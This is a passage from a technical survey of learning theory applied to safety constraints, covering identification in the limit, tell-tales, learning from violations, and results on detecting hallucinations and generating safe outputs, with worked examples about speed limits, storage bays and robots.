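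This would be dangerous for positions on a floor, because the hull of two positions on opposite sides of an obstacle crosses the obstacle. Convexity is more plausible for averages over many runs. Suppose a delivery robot averages x minutes per shift near people and y minutes at high speed, and the hidden limits are x ≤ 8, y ≤ 6 and x + y ≤ 10. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to choose between two permitted ways of driving, its averages are halfway between theirs, so it also obeys all three limits. It can reach any other point on the line between them by changing the odds.

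The learner can therefore proceed as follows.

1. Work out the averages (x, y) for each demonstrated way of driving.
2. Take the convex hull of these points as the permitted set.
3. For a new task, choose the most useful way of driving whose averages lie in the hull.

If the demonstrations have averages (0, 0), (8, 2) and (0, 6), the hull is a triangle. It contains (4, 4), which no demonstration has as its average, so the learner has generalised. It leaves out (4, 6), which is also permitted. The hull always lies inside the true set, so the guess may be too strict but never too lax.

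The true set in this example has five corners, at (0, 0), (8, 0), (8, 2), (4, 6) and (0, 6). The hull equals the true set once all five have appeared, and no smaller collection of points is enough. The corners are like a tell-tale for the polytope, but only by analogy, because Angluin's theorem covers classes whose candidates can be put in a numbered list, and here the limits can be any real numbers.

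Drivers who pursue a goal as far as the limits allow tend to end up at the corners, while cautious drivers would stay away from them. If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of x and y, some corner is always among the best choices. For example, if a minute at high speed is worth twice as much to the driver as a minute near people, the best permitted point is (4, 6). Drivers whose aims vary enough will eventually show the learner every corner, even though it never finds out their aims. If none of them gains anything from high speed, the hull will never reach the limit of 6.

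A constraint on averages can't express "never more than 8 minutes near people in any shift", because a robot that spends no time near people in one shift and 16 minutes in the next still averages 8. The learner also has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from a limited number of shifts. If an estimate is too high, the estimated point may lie outside the true set, and the hull will then include violations.

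### Treating unrecorded actions as forbidden

A learner can also assume that anything missing from the record is forbidden. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) uses a mild form of this assumption to teach a robot when each of its actions is possible. The robot rearranges objects on a table, and its training record consists of each action's number and pictures taken before and after the action.

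For each action, the learner has to find a *precondition*, a list of facts that must be true or false before the robot can carry out the action. For example, the gripper might have to be empty. With m facts, each action has 3ᵐ possible preconditions, because each fact can be required to be true, required to be false or ignored. The learner also has to invent the facts.

1. A neural network sorts the pictures into a finite number of states, and the recorded actions link these states into a graph.
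2. A constraint solver decides which facts hold in each state and gives every action a precondition and effects. Each action must be possible wherever the robot carried it out. If the record shows no attempt at an action in some state, the solver treats the action as impossible there, but it may make exceptions at a penalty.
3. A second network learns to recognise the facts in new pictures, and a search program uses them to find plans.

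Ajith and Chamzas say they need the assumption in the second step because an action with an empty precondition is possible everywhere, so it fits every recorded success. The formula *true* caused the same problem for learners of temporal rules.

They tested this by removing the assumed negatives in two of their three domains, a simulated dinner table and a real one.

| | Simulated table | Real table |
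|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Possible actions | 70 | 64 |
| True number of states | 101 | 71 |
| States the learned facts can distinguish, with negatives | 101 | 71 |
| The same, without negatives | 2 | 2 |
| Unrecorded actions still allowed, with negatives | 9 | 13 |
| The same, without negatives | 6,864 | 6,893 |
| Planning success without negatives | 0% | 0% |

In the second-to-last set of counts, the same action in two different states is two cases. The simulated table has only 101 × 70 = 7,070 such cases, so without negatives the learned preconditions excluded almost nothing. With negatives, the full method succeeded every time on the real table and failed only on some of the longer plans on the simulated table. Ajith and Chamzas also tried removing the negatives while requiring at least the true number of distinct states. The learned preconditions allowed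 just as many unrecorded actions as before, and planning remained poor.

The size of the effect depends partly on how the solver breaks ties. Among otherwise equal solutions, it selects the one with the shortest preconditions, so without negative examples it can leave them empty. If the facts were fixed in advance, a learner could instead require every fact that was the same in all the states where an action succeeded. That precondition is never too lax, and the learner would find it from successes alone.

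The assumed negatives can also be wrong, because the robot may never have tried an action. In one example, the robot had to put a peach and a soup can in new places and finish with a mug in its gripper. The learned plan took 20 actions when four would have been enough, because the shorter plan passed through an arrangement of objects that had never come up during data collection. The data did not come from an efficient demonstrator, who would have been expected to take the shortcut if it were allowed, so its absence is not evidence that it is forbidden.

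The scoring could not detect this kind of mistake because Ajith and Chamzas checked plans against a map covering only the part of the task that appears in the data. The shortest route on that map also takes 20 actions, so a learner that found the four-action route would presumably have received no credit for it.

### What removing the negatives can show

An experiment like this cannot test Angluin's theorem. With 35 facts, the number used for both dinner tables, an action has 3³⁵ (about 5 × 10¹⁶) possible preconditions. This class is finite, so if the facts are known, some learner succeeds from permitted examples alone. The 0% shows only that one learner failed on the data it had. The experiment cannot show whether more data would have helped, but a short proof shows that it would not, because an empty precondition fits any number of successes. A good score without negative examples would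 not have contradicted the theorem either, because a learner can do well on two tables and still fail on another candidate in the class or on the same examples in a different order.

Such a test can measure how much a given learner depends on negatives with a realistic amount of data. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, did this for an agent that learns to reach goals without inferring any constraint. When the agent misses its goal, the learner uses the run both as a successful example of how to reach the places it did visit and as a negative example for the original goal. In a simulated task with a round obstacle, repeated with five random seeds, the agent got stuck when it learned only from the reused successes, improved slowly with only the negatives, and did best with both. Missing a goal in a simulation is harmless, but a negative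 example of a safety constraint would be a violation.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to learning a constraint. During training, a check programmed with the location of a danger zone substituted a safe action for any that would have entered the zone. In some versions it also labelled the dangerous action as a negative example. The researchers then switched the check off and recorded 5,000 test runs for each combination of learner and version. Almost all versions of their own agent still reached their goals and avoided the core of the zone. An older learner that only imitates its reused successes also avoided the core better after training with replaced actions, though it reached its goals less accurately. Such an agent has learned to drive round the zone, but it has no rule specifying which places are forbidden.

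In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) train a learner on both safe and dangerous demonstrations. Their test is a 5 × 5 grid described in text, with one dangerous cell at first and a second one later. The learner estimates the probability that a given action in a given cell is a violation. The training target is 0 for every step of a run that avoids the danger and 1 for every step of a run that enters it.

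They did not try leaving out only the dangerous runs, but every target would then be 0. The best-fitting estimates would also be 0 everywhere, which would mean that nothing is forbidden.

Their comparison removes the whole constraint instead. In ten trials with one dangerous cell, the agent averaged 0.83 violations per run with the learned constraint and 1.76 without any. But an agent with the correct, hand-written constraint averaged 1.10, more than with the learned one, and the results varied widely between trials. Each agent reached the goal safely in only 16 to 21% of runs. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning the constraint correctly.

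The way Chua and colleagues label dangerous runs also marks harmless moves as dangerous. If a run enters a dangerous cell on its fifth move, all five moves get the target 1, even though the first four were harmless. Some harmless actions were rated slightly suspect in the learned estimates. Chou and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that at least one state on a lower-cost trajectory be forbidden, and by changing as few states as possible to find out which.

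## How much negative data is enough: results from 1985 to 2026

Some violations are recorded even though nobody staged them, as when a robot clips a shelf or a reviewer flags a bad output before anyone acts on it. Such a record usually contains only a few of the things the rule forbids, so it falls between Gold's two cases, in which the learner sees either no violations or all of them. How much a few violations help the learner depends mostly on how they were selected.

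### Violations that nobody selects

Shinohara (1985), in *Inductive Inference from Negative Data*, asked whether adding one violation to all the permitted examples makes more classes learnable, but left the question open. Jain and Kinber (2007) report in their survey, *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, that he later found it does not. If every candidate forbids at least n examples, adding n or more arbitrary violations makes no more classes learnable.

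This is because a stricter rule forbids everything that a laxer one does. Suppose the class contains every rule that forbids one or two storage bays. The rule "only bay 3 is forbidden" has no tell-tale. The report "bay 3 is forbidden" fits that rule, but it also fits "bays 3 and 500 are forbidden" and every other stricter rule, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them.

The general proof uses locking sequences again. Let P be any candidate and v something P forbids. The learner sees v first, then permitted examples until it locks onto P. If a stricter candidate Q permitted all those examples, it would also forbid v, so the same sequence could come from Q and the learner would wrongly stay on P. The permitted examples are therefore a tell-tale of P, and the class was already learnable without v.

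One arbitrary report of a forbidden speed was nevertheless enough for the class "some limit or none". The theorem does not cover that class, because "no limit" forbids nothing. A report of any forbidden speed helped, because it showed that a limit existed.

### Violations that a teacher selects

Jain, Case and Baliga (1995), in *Language learning with some negative information*, considered a teacher who selects a few violations for each rule. The gain is enormous. According to Jain and Kinber, two selected violations allow a single program to learn every set that any program can list, which is more than complete labels allow. (The learner answers with a program that lists the permitted set.)

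This power comes from a code agreed between teacher and learner, which no accident log has. Suppose every candidate rule forbids all bays whose numbers end in 9. Teacher and learner could agree that a report of bay 379 means "rule 37 on the list". The learner could then identify the rule from the report, despite already knowing that bay 379 was forbidden.

To weaken such codes, the 1995 paper adapted a model that Motoki considered in 1991. Each rule has a *core* of at most n violations. The record must include the core and may include any other violations, but it doesn't mark which reports belong to the core. Jain and Kinber report that when cores can be any finite size, programs can learn as much as they can from complete labels, and that each increase in n lets programs learn further classes.

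Those further classes are not indexed families. For an indexed family, a core of one violation is always enough. For example, none of the rules that forbid a finite list of bays has a tell-tale, but the core can be the highest-numbered forbidden bay. The learner permits every bay above the highest one reported, and below it permits only the bays the robot has visited. If bays 3 and 8 are forbidden, bay 8 is reported, and the robot has visited 0, 1, 2 and 5, the learner forbids 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Once the robot has also visited 4, 6 and 7, the learner forbids only 3 and 8, which is correct. After the highest forbidden bay is reported, the learner never permits a forbidden bay. But if only bay 3 is ever reported, it permits bay 8 forever.

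The tell-tale condition still requires a finite set T of permitted examples for each candidate P, but a stricter candidate may now permit all of T, provided its core contains something that P permits. If every core is empty, this is Angluin's original condition.

Every indexed family C₁, C₂, C₃, … meets the new condition with cores of at most one violation. For each Cᵢ, the set Tᵢ consists of one example that Cᵢ permits and Cⱼ forbids for each earlier Cⱼ where such an example exists. The learner guesses the first candidate Cᵢ that agrees with all the labels so far and whose Tᵢ has appeared in full.

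Let P be the true set, first listed at position k. Permitted examples rule out every earlier candidate that lacks part of P. The learner could still wrongly settle on a *rival*, an earlier candidate that properly contains P and whose T lies entirely inside P. Suppose Cⱼ and Cᵢ are rivals, with Cⱼ listed first. If Cᵢ permitted anything that Cⱼ forbids, Tᵢ would include such an example. But Tᵢ lies inside P, and P lies inside Cⱼ, so Cᵢ must lie inside Cⱼ. The rivals are therefore nested, with the last one innermost. Let the core of P be one example that the last rival permits and P forbids. Every other rival also permits this example, so reporting it as forbidden rules out all the rivals, and the learner settles on P.

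A program can carry this out by searching for the members of each Tᵢ step by step, as Angluin's learner does with tell-tales. It does not need to compute the cores, because the teacher does that. When the negative examples come from accidents, no teacher selects them, and the log may never contain the one violation that matters.

### Corrections to the learner's own guess

A supervisor can also respond to the learner's current guess. In a model that Jain and Kinber developed, a teacher names one forbidden thing whenever the guess permits any. For an indexed family, Gold's method of guessing the first candidate that fits still works, because a correction refutes any guess that is too lax. If the true rule is number k on the list, the learner needs at most k − 1 corrections.

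This suits safety work, because a reviewer can correct a proposed rule on paper before any machine acts on it. But the reviewer must know the true rule and be able to find a flaw in a proposed rule that may permit infinitely many things.

Jain and Kinber's *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* shows that corrections cannot always replace complete labels outside indexed families. But they can be much quicker. The later survey describes classes for which a learner needs only one change of mind if the teacher always names the smallest error, while no fixed number of changes is enough with complete labels.

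### Learning from violations alone

An incident database may contain only violations. As Shinohara points out, learning a rule from its violations is the same task as learning the forbidden set from its members, so Angluin's theorem applies with "permitted" and "forbidden" exchanged. Each rule R needs a finite set of violations that includes at least one case permitted by each rule whose forbidden set is a proper subset of R's. Rules that forbid nothing are excluded because they have no violations.

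Learning from violations alone also reverses which error the data can correct: a guess that is too lax can be corrected, but one that is too strict cannot. The lax guess permits some violation that eventually appears in the record, whereas the strict guess forbids every violation as well as something harmless, so no violation can contradict it.

Any finite list of forbidden bays can be learned this way. The learner forbids exactly the bays where an accident has been reported, so its guess is right once every forbidden bay has had one. Until then, it permits the forbidden bays that nobody has entered.

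Conversely, some classes can be learned from permitted examples but not from violations. Suppose a mail program may always write to its owner, at address 0, and possibly to one other approved address. Permitted examples identify the rule because every permitted set is finite. But any finite set of forbidden messages leaves out some address that could be the approved one, so the rule "write only to the owner" has no tell-tale among its violations. Shinohara proved the same for the class of all finite permitted lists.

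He also proved that finite thickness makes a class learnable from either kind of example. Pick any x that the true rule permits. A rule with a smaller forbidden set must permit x as well, and only finitely many candidates do. One violation for each of these rivals completes the tell-tale. For the radio rule "multiples of 6", the forbidden transmissions at ticks 2 and 3 are enough. Tick 2 rules out "multiples of 2", and tick 3 rules out "multiples of 3". ("Multiples of 1" forbids nothing, so it is not in the class.)

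| Class of rules | From permitted examples alone | From violations alone |
|---|---|---|
| a finite, non-empty list of bays is forbidden | no | yes |
| only the owner and at most one other address are permitted | yes | no |
| upper speed limits 0, 1, 2, … | yes | yes |
| multiples of i, for i = 2, 3, 4, … | yes | yes |
| either the permitted or the forbidden list is finite (neither empty) | no | no |

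### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that training for language models should focus on what people reject. The paper claims that preferences depend on context and can't be fully listed, whereas prohibitions are "discrete, finite, independently verifiable" and so accumulate towards a stable boundary. It is a position paper with no new experiments, but it cites earlier work, including a method that only penalised wrong answers and still matched standard training on mathematics problems.

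A finite list of rules can forbid infinitely many outputs. A ban on generating malware is one rule, but it forbids an unlimited number of programs, and the theorem about finite forbidden lists covers only a finite number of forbidden outputs. A learner that memorises rejected programs will permit the next piece of malware, so it has to generalise, and then its class needs tell-tales for the forbidden sets. A class can easily lack them. In the mail program example, no number of rejected messages establishes even a rule that sounds as discrete and checkable as "write to nobody but the owner" if there might be an exception.

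Cheng also claims that learning converges because each added prohibition shrinks the permitted set. The set does shrink, but it need not become correct in any finite time. If a road has a speed limit of 50, a learner could rule out each forbidden speed as someone reports it. After a million reports, the learner would still permit infinitely many forbidden speeds. To conclude "at most 50", the learner must already know that the forbidden speeds form an unbroken range.

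The philosophical support comes from Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations proves it. But for constraints, a permitted example refutes a guess that is too strict just as conclusively as a violation refutes one that is too lax. Swapping "permitted" and "forbidden" in every candidate also turns any class of constraints that is easier to learn from violations into one that is easier to learn from permitted examples, so negative data has no general advantage. If real prohibitions are easier to learn, that must be because of what people choose to prohibit, and the paper supports this with examples rather than measurements.

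Parts of the argument still hold. A learner that sees only violations, if it sees enough of them, will err by being too strict, which is safer than being too lenient. The paper's explanation of why penalties alone can work is also plausible. A language model already has a strong prior about what a good answer looks like, so the penalties only need to remove the bad ones. In learning-theoretic terms, earlier training has narrowed the class. Cheng contrasts prohibitions with rankings of better and worse answers, so these theorems don't address the separate claim that rankings teach models to flatter their users.

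### Checking a system without learning the rule

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know whether a finished system obeys a rule. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for models that may produce false statements. The detector receives examples from the correct set K and can test whether the model would produce any given output. After each example, it reports whether all the model's outputs lie in K. It succeeds if its reports are always correct from some point on.

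A class has such a detector, trained only on correct examples, exactly when the class is identifiable in the limit. The proof converts a detector into an algorithm that identifies the class, and such an algorithm into a detector.

- *A learner gives a detector.* After t examples, take the learner's current guess and go through the first t elements of the domain. Raise the alarm if the model produces one that the guess excludes. Once the learner has settled on K, any alarm is justified, and if the model ever leaves K, the search eventually reaches an output that proves it.
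- *A detector gives a learner.* After t examples, keep those of the first t candidates that contain every example. Run the detector on each one as if it were a model's set of outputs, and guess the first candidate that the detector clears. Examples refute the earlier candidates that lack part of K, the detector eventually rejects those that properly contain K, and it clears K itself.

In the second construction, the detector keeps the learner away from candidates that are too lax, as tell-tales would.

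Detection can work even when one candidate in a class contains all the others. Among the radio rules, the multiples of 1 contain every other candidate, but each rule has a tell-tale, so a detector exists. Suppose the true rule is "multiples of 6", the device under test transmits at every multiple of 3, and the examples begin 18, 12, 30. The learner that takes the greatest common divisor guesses 6 from the second example onwards. After the third example, the detector checks ticks 1, 2 and 3, finds that the device transmits at tick 3, and raises a permanent alarm. No detector works for "some limit or none", because permitted speeds cannot show whether a car that will drive at any speed is breaking a rule.

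The impossibility depends on the system having infinitely many possible outputs. If there are only finitely many, the detector can keep the alarm on until every output it has found has also appeared among the correct examples. This is the same approach as the whitelist, and it would reject a flawless system until the correct examples included every output the system could produce.

Complete labels make detection possible for every class. The detector raises the alarm whenever the model produces something labelled incorrect, and only then, so it never raises a false alarm. It uses neither the correct examples nor the list of candidates, so violations alone are enough for detection, even for the mail program, whose rule nobody can learn from them. For indexed families, correct examples and one well-chosen violation per rule are also enough, because a learner can succeed with them and any successful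 learner can be turned into a detector.

Karbasi and colleagues think their result helps explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their outputs, has been so important. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it assumes that every incorrect statement eventually appears with its label, whereas human raters judge a finite sample that they or the developers have chosen. An alarm based on such a sample is reliable, but the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the model makes no incorrect statements.

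### A harmful set inside the target

A model might learn from a large body of text, some of it harmful, and a separate collection of harmful text. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with a target set K and a harmful set H, each from its own class. The learner sees every member of K labelled 1 and every member of H labelled 0, in any order. An example that belongs to both eventually appears with both labels. The learner must identify the safe set, K without H.

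They use an adversary argument to prove that, for some pairs of classes, no learner succeeds. In their construction, the target is all the integers. Every harmful candidate contains 0, 2, 4, …, and the candidates differ only in which negative integers they include. One includes none, one includes all of them, and each of the others includes those from −1 down to −a for some a.

1. Present integers as members of the target, and 0, 2, 4, … as harmful. Wait until the learner guesses that the odd positive numbers and all the negative numbers are safe.
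2. Report that −1 is harmful, and carry on until the learner guesses that the safe numbers are the odd positive ones and those from −2 downwards.
3. Report −2, and continue in the same way.

If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, the adversary reports no more negative numbers, and the learner fails on that harmful set. Otherwise every negative number is harmful, only the odd positive numbers are safe, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

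Anastasopoulos and colleagues explain the failure by saying that some strings may be neither safe nor harmful, so the harmful examples need not include all the negative ones. That can happen in their model, but not in this construction. The target contains every integer, so each integer is either safe or harmful, and every harmful one eventually appears with the label 0.

The learner has no confirmed safe examples. The label 1 shows only that a number belongs to the target, which is true of every number, and a number labelled 1 may later be labelled 0. The learner is in effect learning H from violations alone. The harmful set that contains all the negative integers has no tell-tale, because any finite part of it also fits a harmful set that stops at some −a. This is another case of "some limit or none", where the limit is on how far down the harm extends. Anastasopoulos and colleagues come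 close to this explanation earlier in the paper, where they note that an example from K cannot immediately count as a positive one.

One reliable report that some negative integer is safe would rule out the troublesome candidate, and the learner could then take the lowest harmful number seen so far as the boundary. More harmful examples would not help, because the learner already gets all of them.

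### Producing safe outputs

For a text generator, continually producing new members of the safe set is an easier goal than identifying the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, without a harmful set, this goal is achievable for every countable class of infinite sets. Anastasopoulos and colleagues add the harmful set and also require that, if only finitely many safe outputs exist, or none, the generator eventually report this and keep reporting it.

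That duty makes the task impossible in general. Suppose the target is all the integers, and the harmful set is either every integer from −a upwards, for some a, or every integer. Whenever the generator produces a number, the adversary extends the harmful set a little further down. A generator that eventually succeeds against every harmful set of the first kind will therefore keep producing numbers forever when nothing is safe.

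Anastasopoulos and colleagues try to prove the broader claim that a method for every safe-generation problem would also identify every class in the limit. Their proof, as published in January 2026, runs the generator on pairs of candidates to find which lies inside which, then guesses the strictest candidate that fits the examples. The proof fails because it assumes there is a time by which the examples have ruled out every candidate stricter than the true one. With infinitely many such candidates, there may be no such time. For speed limits, it is obvious which candidate lies inside which, but guessing the strictest gives the highest-speed learner, which never settles when the road has no limit.

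The conclusion can still be proved by using the generator as a detector. The generator receives a candidate as the target and the learner's own examples as the harmful set. If it eventually signals that nothing safe remains, the candidate permits nothing beyond the true set, and the learner of Karbasi and colleagues can then be used. The definition treats a finite remainder as nothing, so each example should first be replaced by infinitely many numbered copies. The paper also claims the conclusion for a relaxed version of the task, in which the generator may output anything once no safe output exists, but this argument does not extend to that version.

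Safe generation becomes possible under several extra conditions.

| What the engineer knows | Can a generator succeed? |
|---|---|
| both classes are identifiable | not always, if the generator is a program |
| for any two candidates, whether the target lies inside the harmful set | not always |
| both of these | yes |
| every target candidate has infinitely many members outside every harmful candidate | yes |
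| only finitely many members of the target are harmful | yes |

Identifiability alone can fail because no program can decide in general whether one set is a subset of another. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show this with a set that contains 0 only if a given program halts.

When infinitely many safe outputs always remain, the generator can draw from a target candidate no larger than the true target and avoid a harmful candidate no smaller than the true harmful set. Without that assumption, this caution may leave it with no outputs to choose from, even though safe outputs exist.

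If the target has only finitely many harmful members, the generator doesn't need the harmful examples. Each harmful member eventually appears among the target examples, and a generator that produces only unseen members will never produce it after that. The generator may still produce harmful members that haven't appeared yet, and there is no limit on how long it can take for all of them to appear.

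## Wrong or missing examples, and weaker goals

Angluin's theorem assumes a record without mistakes or gaps, and it requires the learner to settle on exactly the right candidate. Real records have both faults, and an engineer may not need the exact rule. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how relaxing these requirements changes the result.

### One mistaken demonstration

Suppose exactly one storage bay is forbidden, and the robot's record may contain one mistake. The robot visits bays 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, once each. If bay 7 is forbidden, the visit to bay 7 was the mistake, and the same goes for any other bay. The record fits every candidate equally well, so no learner can tell them apart. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a single wrong example makes the class unlearnable. Without errors, any one permitted bay is a tell-tale.

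Whole-number speed limits fail too. If a driver does 51 once and otherwise uses only the speeds from 0 to 50, the limit could be 51, or it could be 50 and the driver broke it once.

A learner can still identify the radio rule if it knows that at most k transmissions were mistakes, because a laxer rule in that class always permits infinitely many extra ticks, and k mistakes cannot account for them all. The learner can wait for more than k ticks and then guess the largest i that divides all but at most k of them. For the ticks 18, 7, 12 and 30 with k = 1, that gives 6. If the learner knows only that the number of mistakes is finite, an adversary can make it fail by showing multiples of 6 until it guesses 6, adding one odd multiple of 3, and repeating this forever. The true rule is then "multiples of 3", but the learner guesses 6 infinitely often.

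### Pairs with one permitted member

Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs of examples. Exactly one member of each pair is permitted, but the learner does not know which. Every permitted example has to appear in some pair, while some violations may never appear. Researchers collect labels of this kind when labels for individual items are sensitive or expensive. (A comparison such as "x is better than y" is different, because it also reveals the direction.)

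If exactly one bay is forbidden, every correct pair contains it. The learner can therefore count how many pairs omit each bay and guess that the bay with the lowest count is forbidden. In an example from the paper, bay 3 is forbidden and the pairs are {3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. The pair {0, 4} is wrong because both bays are permitted.

| Bay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
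| Pairs that miss it | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The count for bay 3 never exceeds the number of wrong pairs. Every other count grows without limit, because infinitely many permitted bays have yet to appear, and all but finitely many of them will appear in a pair with bay 3. So the learner succeeds despite any finite number of wrong pairs, even if it isn't given that number.

This method requires more than permitted examples. Each correct pair contains a violation, so whoever supplies the pairs must already know about some violations. The method also stops working if exactly two bays are forbidden, even when every pair is correct. For example, one rule might forbid bays 3 and 8, and another might forbid bays 3 and 9. The pair {8, 9} fits both rules, and so does bay 3 paired with any bay other than 8 or 9. These pairs include every bay that either rule permits, so the learner cannot tell the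 two rules apart even from an endless record of them.

For a known limit of k wrong pairs, Li and colleagues prove that a class is learnable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Every candidate has a finite set T of permitted examples such that each stricter candidate forbids at least 2k + 1 members of T.
- If neither of two candidates contains the other, then every example in the domain is permitted by at least one of them, and at least 2k + 1 examples are permitted by both.

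The class must exclude candidates that permit everything or nothing, because no correct pair exists for them. With k = 0, the condition on T is Angluin's. The factor of 2 arises because an adversary can split the errors between two candidates. Suppose the limit is either 50 or 52, and one pair may be wrong.

| Pair of speeds | If the limit is 50 | If the limit is 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 60 | wrong, both forbidden | correct |
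| 10 and 52 | correct | wrong, both permitted |
| any speed up to 50, with 60 | correct | correct |

A record that contains each of the top two pairs once and otherwise only pairs of the last kind has one error under either limit. The two limits differ on only two speeds, but the theorem requires three. If all limits are multiples of 10, the speeds 41 to 50 can serve as T for "at most 50". Every stricter limit forbids all ten, so the class tolerates up to four wrong pairs.

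The condition on overlapping candidates rules out many ordinary constraints. The ranges "between 10 and 60" and "between 20 and 70" both forbid a speed of 5. The pairs {30, 5} and {15, 65} fit both ranges, and similar pairs cover every other speed that either range permits. Ranges with a minimum and a maximum can therefore be learned from permitted examples but not from pairs, even without errors.

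Assuming only finitely many errors in an endless record is also generous. Li and colleagues prove that if the number of wrong pairs may grow without bound, however slowly, any two candidates can produce the same record. The adversary repeats one uninformative pair almost all the time and adds informative ones only as the error allowance grows. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a sensor that errs once in a million readings. If exactly one bay is forbidden, the learner still succeeds if, from some point on, the number of different permitted bays in correct pairs exceeds the number of wrong pairs by more than one.

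### Permitted behaviour that never appears

A demonstrator may also leave things out. Kleinberg and Wei let the demonstrator show any infinite subset C of the true permitted set K. The learner can no longer be expected to find K, because other candidates may also contain C. They instead require the learner's guess, from some point on, to contain all of C and lie inside K. Such a guess covers everything the demonstrator will ever do and permits no violation. The guess may be an intersection of several candidates.

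Their exact condition is again a tell-tale condition, and it must hold for every infinite subset C of every candidate. If we keep only each candidate's members in C and discard the candidates left with finitely many, every remaining set must have a tell-tale.

The radio rules and minimum distances both pass. If the rule is "multiples of 6" but the device transmits only at multiples of 12, the learner that takes the greatest common divisor settles on 12. That guess is too strict, but it is safe and covers everything the device does. If a robot must stay 30 metres from people but always keeps at least 35 metres away, the learner settles on the smallest distance the robot uses.

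The class with one forbidden bay fails, for instance, when bay 7 is forbidden and the robot visits only even-numbered bays. Among the even bays, "only 7 is forbidden" forbids nothing, while "only 4 is forbidden" forbids one bay. The reduced class is therefore "at most one bay is forbidden", in which "nothing is forbidden" has no tell-tale. Kleinberg and Wei show that no learner can reach even the weaker goal here, whatever sets it is allowed to guess.

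Speed limits with fractions fail for a subtler reason. A driver might use every fractional speed below 50 but never 50 itself. The learner then sees examples of "less than 50" instead of "at most 50", and "less than 50" has no tell-tale. The highest-speed learner's guesses are all still safe, but it revises them forever and none of them covers everything the driver does.

A class may be learnable only because of one example. Suppose a warehouse with no forbidden bay also lets robots use the loading ramp, while a warehouse with one forbidden bay does not. The ramp is then a tell-tale of "nothing is forbidden", and the class is learnable. If the robots never happen to use the ramp, the class is unlearnable again. Kleinberg and Wei give an abstract version of this case to show how brittle Angluin's condition can be when an example is missing.

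Safe action remains possible in all these classes if every candidate is infinite. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for any numbered list of infinite candidates, a learner can reach a point after which it produces only new permitted examples, even from a partial record. The learner takes the candidates that fit the record, in order, and intersects as many as it can while the intersection stays infinite. If it never has to stop but the intersection of all of them is finite, it uses only the first t candidates after t observations.

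With one forbidden bay, this means after t observations the robot avoids the t lowest-numbered bays missing from the record. If bay 7 is forbidden, the robot avoids it from the eighth observation onwards, even if it only sees visits to even-numbered bays. It never learns the rule, and it avoids more and more harmless bays, though there are always infinitely many left for it to enter. The engineer can't tell when the robot has become safe, because that depends on which bay is forbidden.

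A more elaborate version limits how much the robot gives up. If the record covers a share α of the permitted set (measured along a fixed list, in the long run), the learner's outputs cover a share of at least α/2. No algorithm can guarantee more. For example, if a demonstrator visits half the permitted bays, the robot's outputs cover at least a quarter of them.

### Keeping several guesses

A learner that may name two candidates at once can solve "some limit or none". It always names "no limit" and a limit equal to the highest speed seen so far. If the road has a limit, the highest speed seen eventually reaches it, and if it has none, "no limit" is right from the start.

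Charikar and colleagues generalise Angluin's condition to k guesses by defining levels. A candidate is at level 1 if it has an ordinary tell-tale. It is at level k if it has a finite subset T such that every stricter candidate containing T is at level k − 1. A candidate at one level is also at all higher levels. A learner with k guesses succeeds exactly when every candidate is at level k.

Each particular speed limit is at level 1. "No limit" is not at level 1, but it is at level 2 with any finite T, because every stricter candidate is at level 1. Two guesses are therefore enough. If any finite number of bays may be forbidden, however, no candidate is at level 1. For any candidate and any finite set of examples it permits, infinitely many stricter candidates also permit the whole set. So no candidate is at level 2 either, and the same reasoning rules out every higher level.

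The learner for k guesses works down from level k. It guesses the first candidate that fits the examples and whose T has appeared in full. If that candidate is too lax, the true one lies inside it and contains T, so the learner then searches only the candidates that meet both conditions, using their tell-tales for level k − 1.

The engineer cannot tell which guess is right. A machine can still act safely by doing only what all the guesses permit, because once the right guess is always among them, anything they all permit is in the true set. For speed limits, this means staying at or below the highest speed seen so far, so the second guess does not let the machine go any faster.

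### Examples in random order

All the results so far assume that an adversary chooses the examples, along with any errors and omissions. Johnson and Shafer object that real learners do not face such adversaries, and the theorems on wrong pairs and partial records do not address this objection.

The results on random examples answer part of the objection. Suppose each example is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that gives positive probability to every permitted example and to nothing else. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that if a class is identifiable in Gold's sense, some learner's probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the class is not identifiable, no learner's probability of error falls to zero for every candidate and distribution. Charikar and colleagues prove the same for k guesses. They also show that if a class cannot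 be learned with k guesses, every learner has some distribution on which it fails to settle with probability at least 1/(k + 1), which is one half for a single guess.

Impossibility in Gold's model therefore does not depend on a contrived order of examples, but it may still depend on a contrived distribution, because the learner has to succeed on every distribution. The impossibility can disappear if the engineer knows something about how often drivers travel at the limit. Suppose the engineer knows that, on any road with a limit, drivers travel at exactly the limit at least 1% of the time. The learner can then guess "no limit" whenever the highest speed so far makes up less than 0.5% of the observations, and otherwise guess that speed. With probability 1, this eventually gives the right answer, even on a road without a limit, where successive highest speeds become rarer and rarer.

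The exponential rate is also a limited guarantee, because how fast the probability of error falls depends on the distribution. If drivers travel at the limit in 1% of observations, the highest-speed learner is wrong after 500 observations with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If they do so in 0.01%, the probability is about 95%. An engineer who does not know this frequency cannot tell how many observations are enough.

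### When the true rule is not in the class

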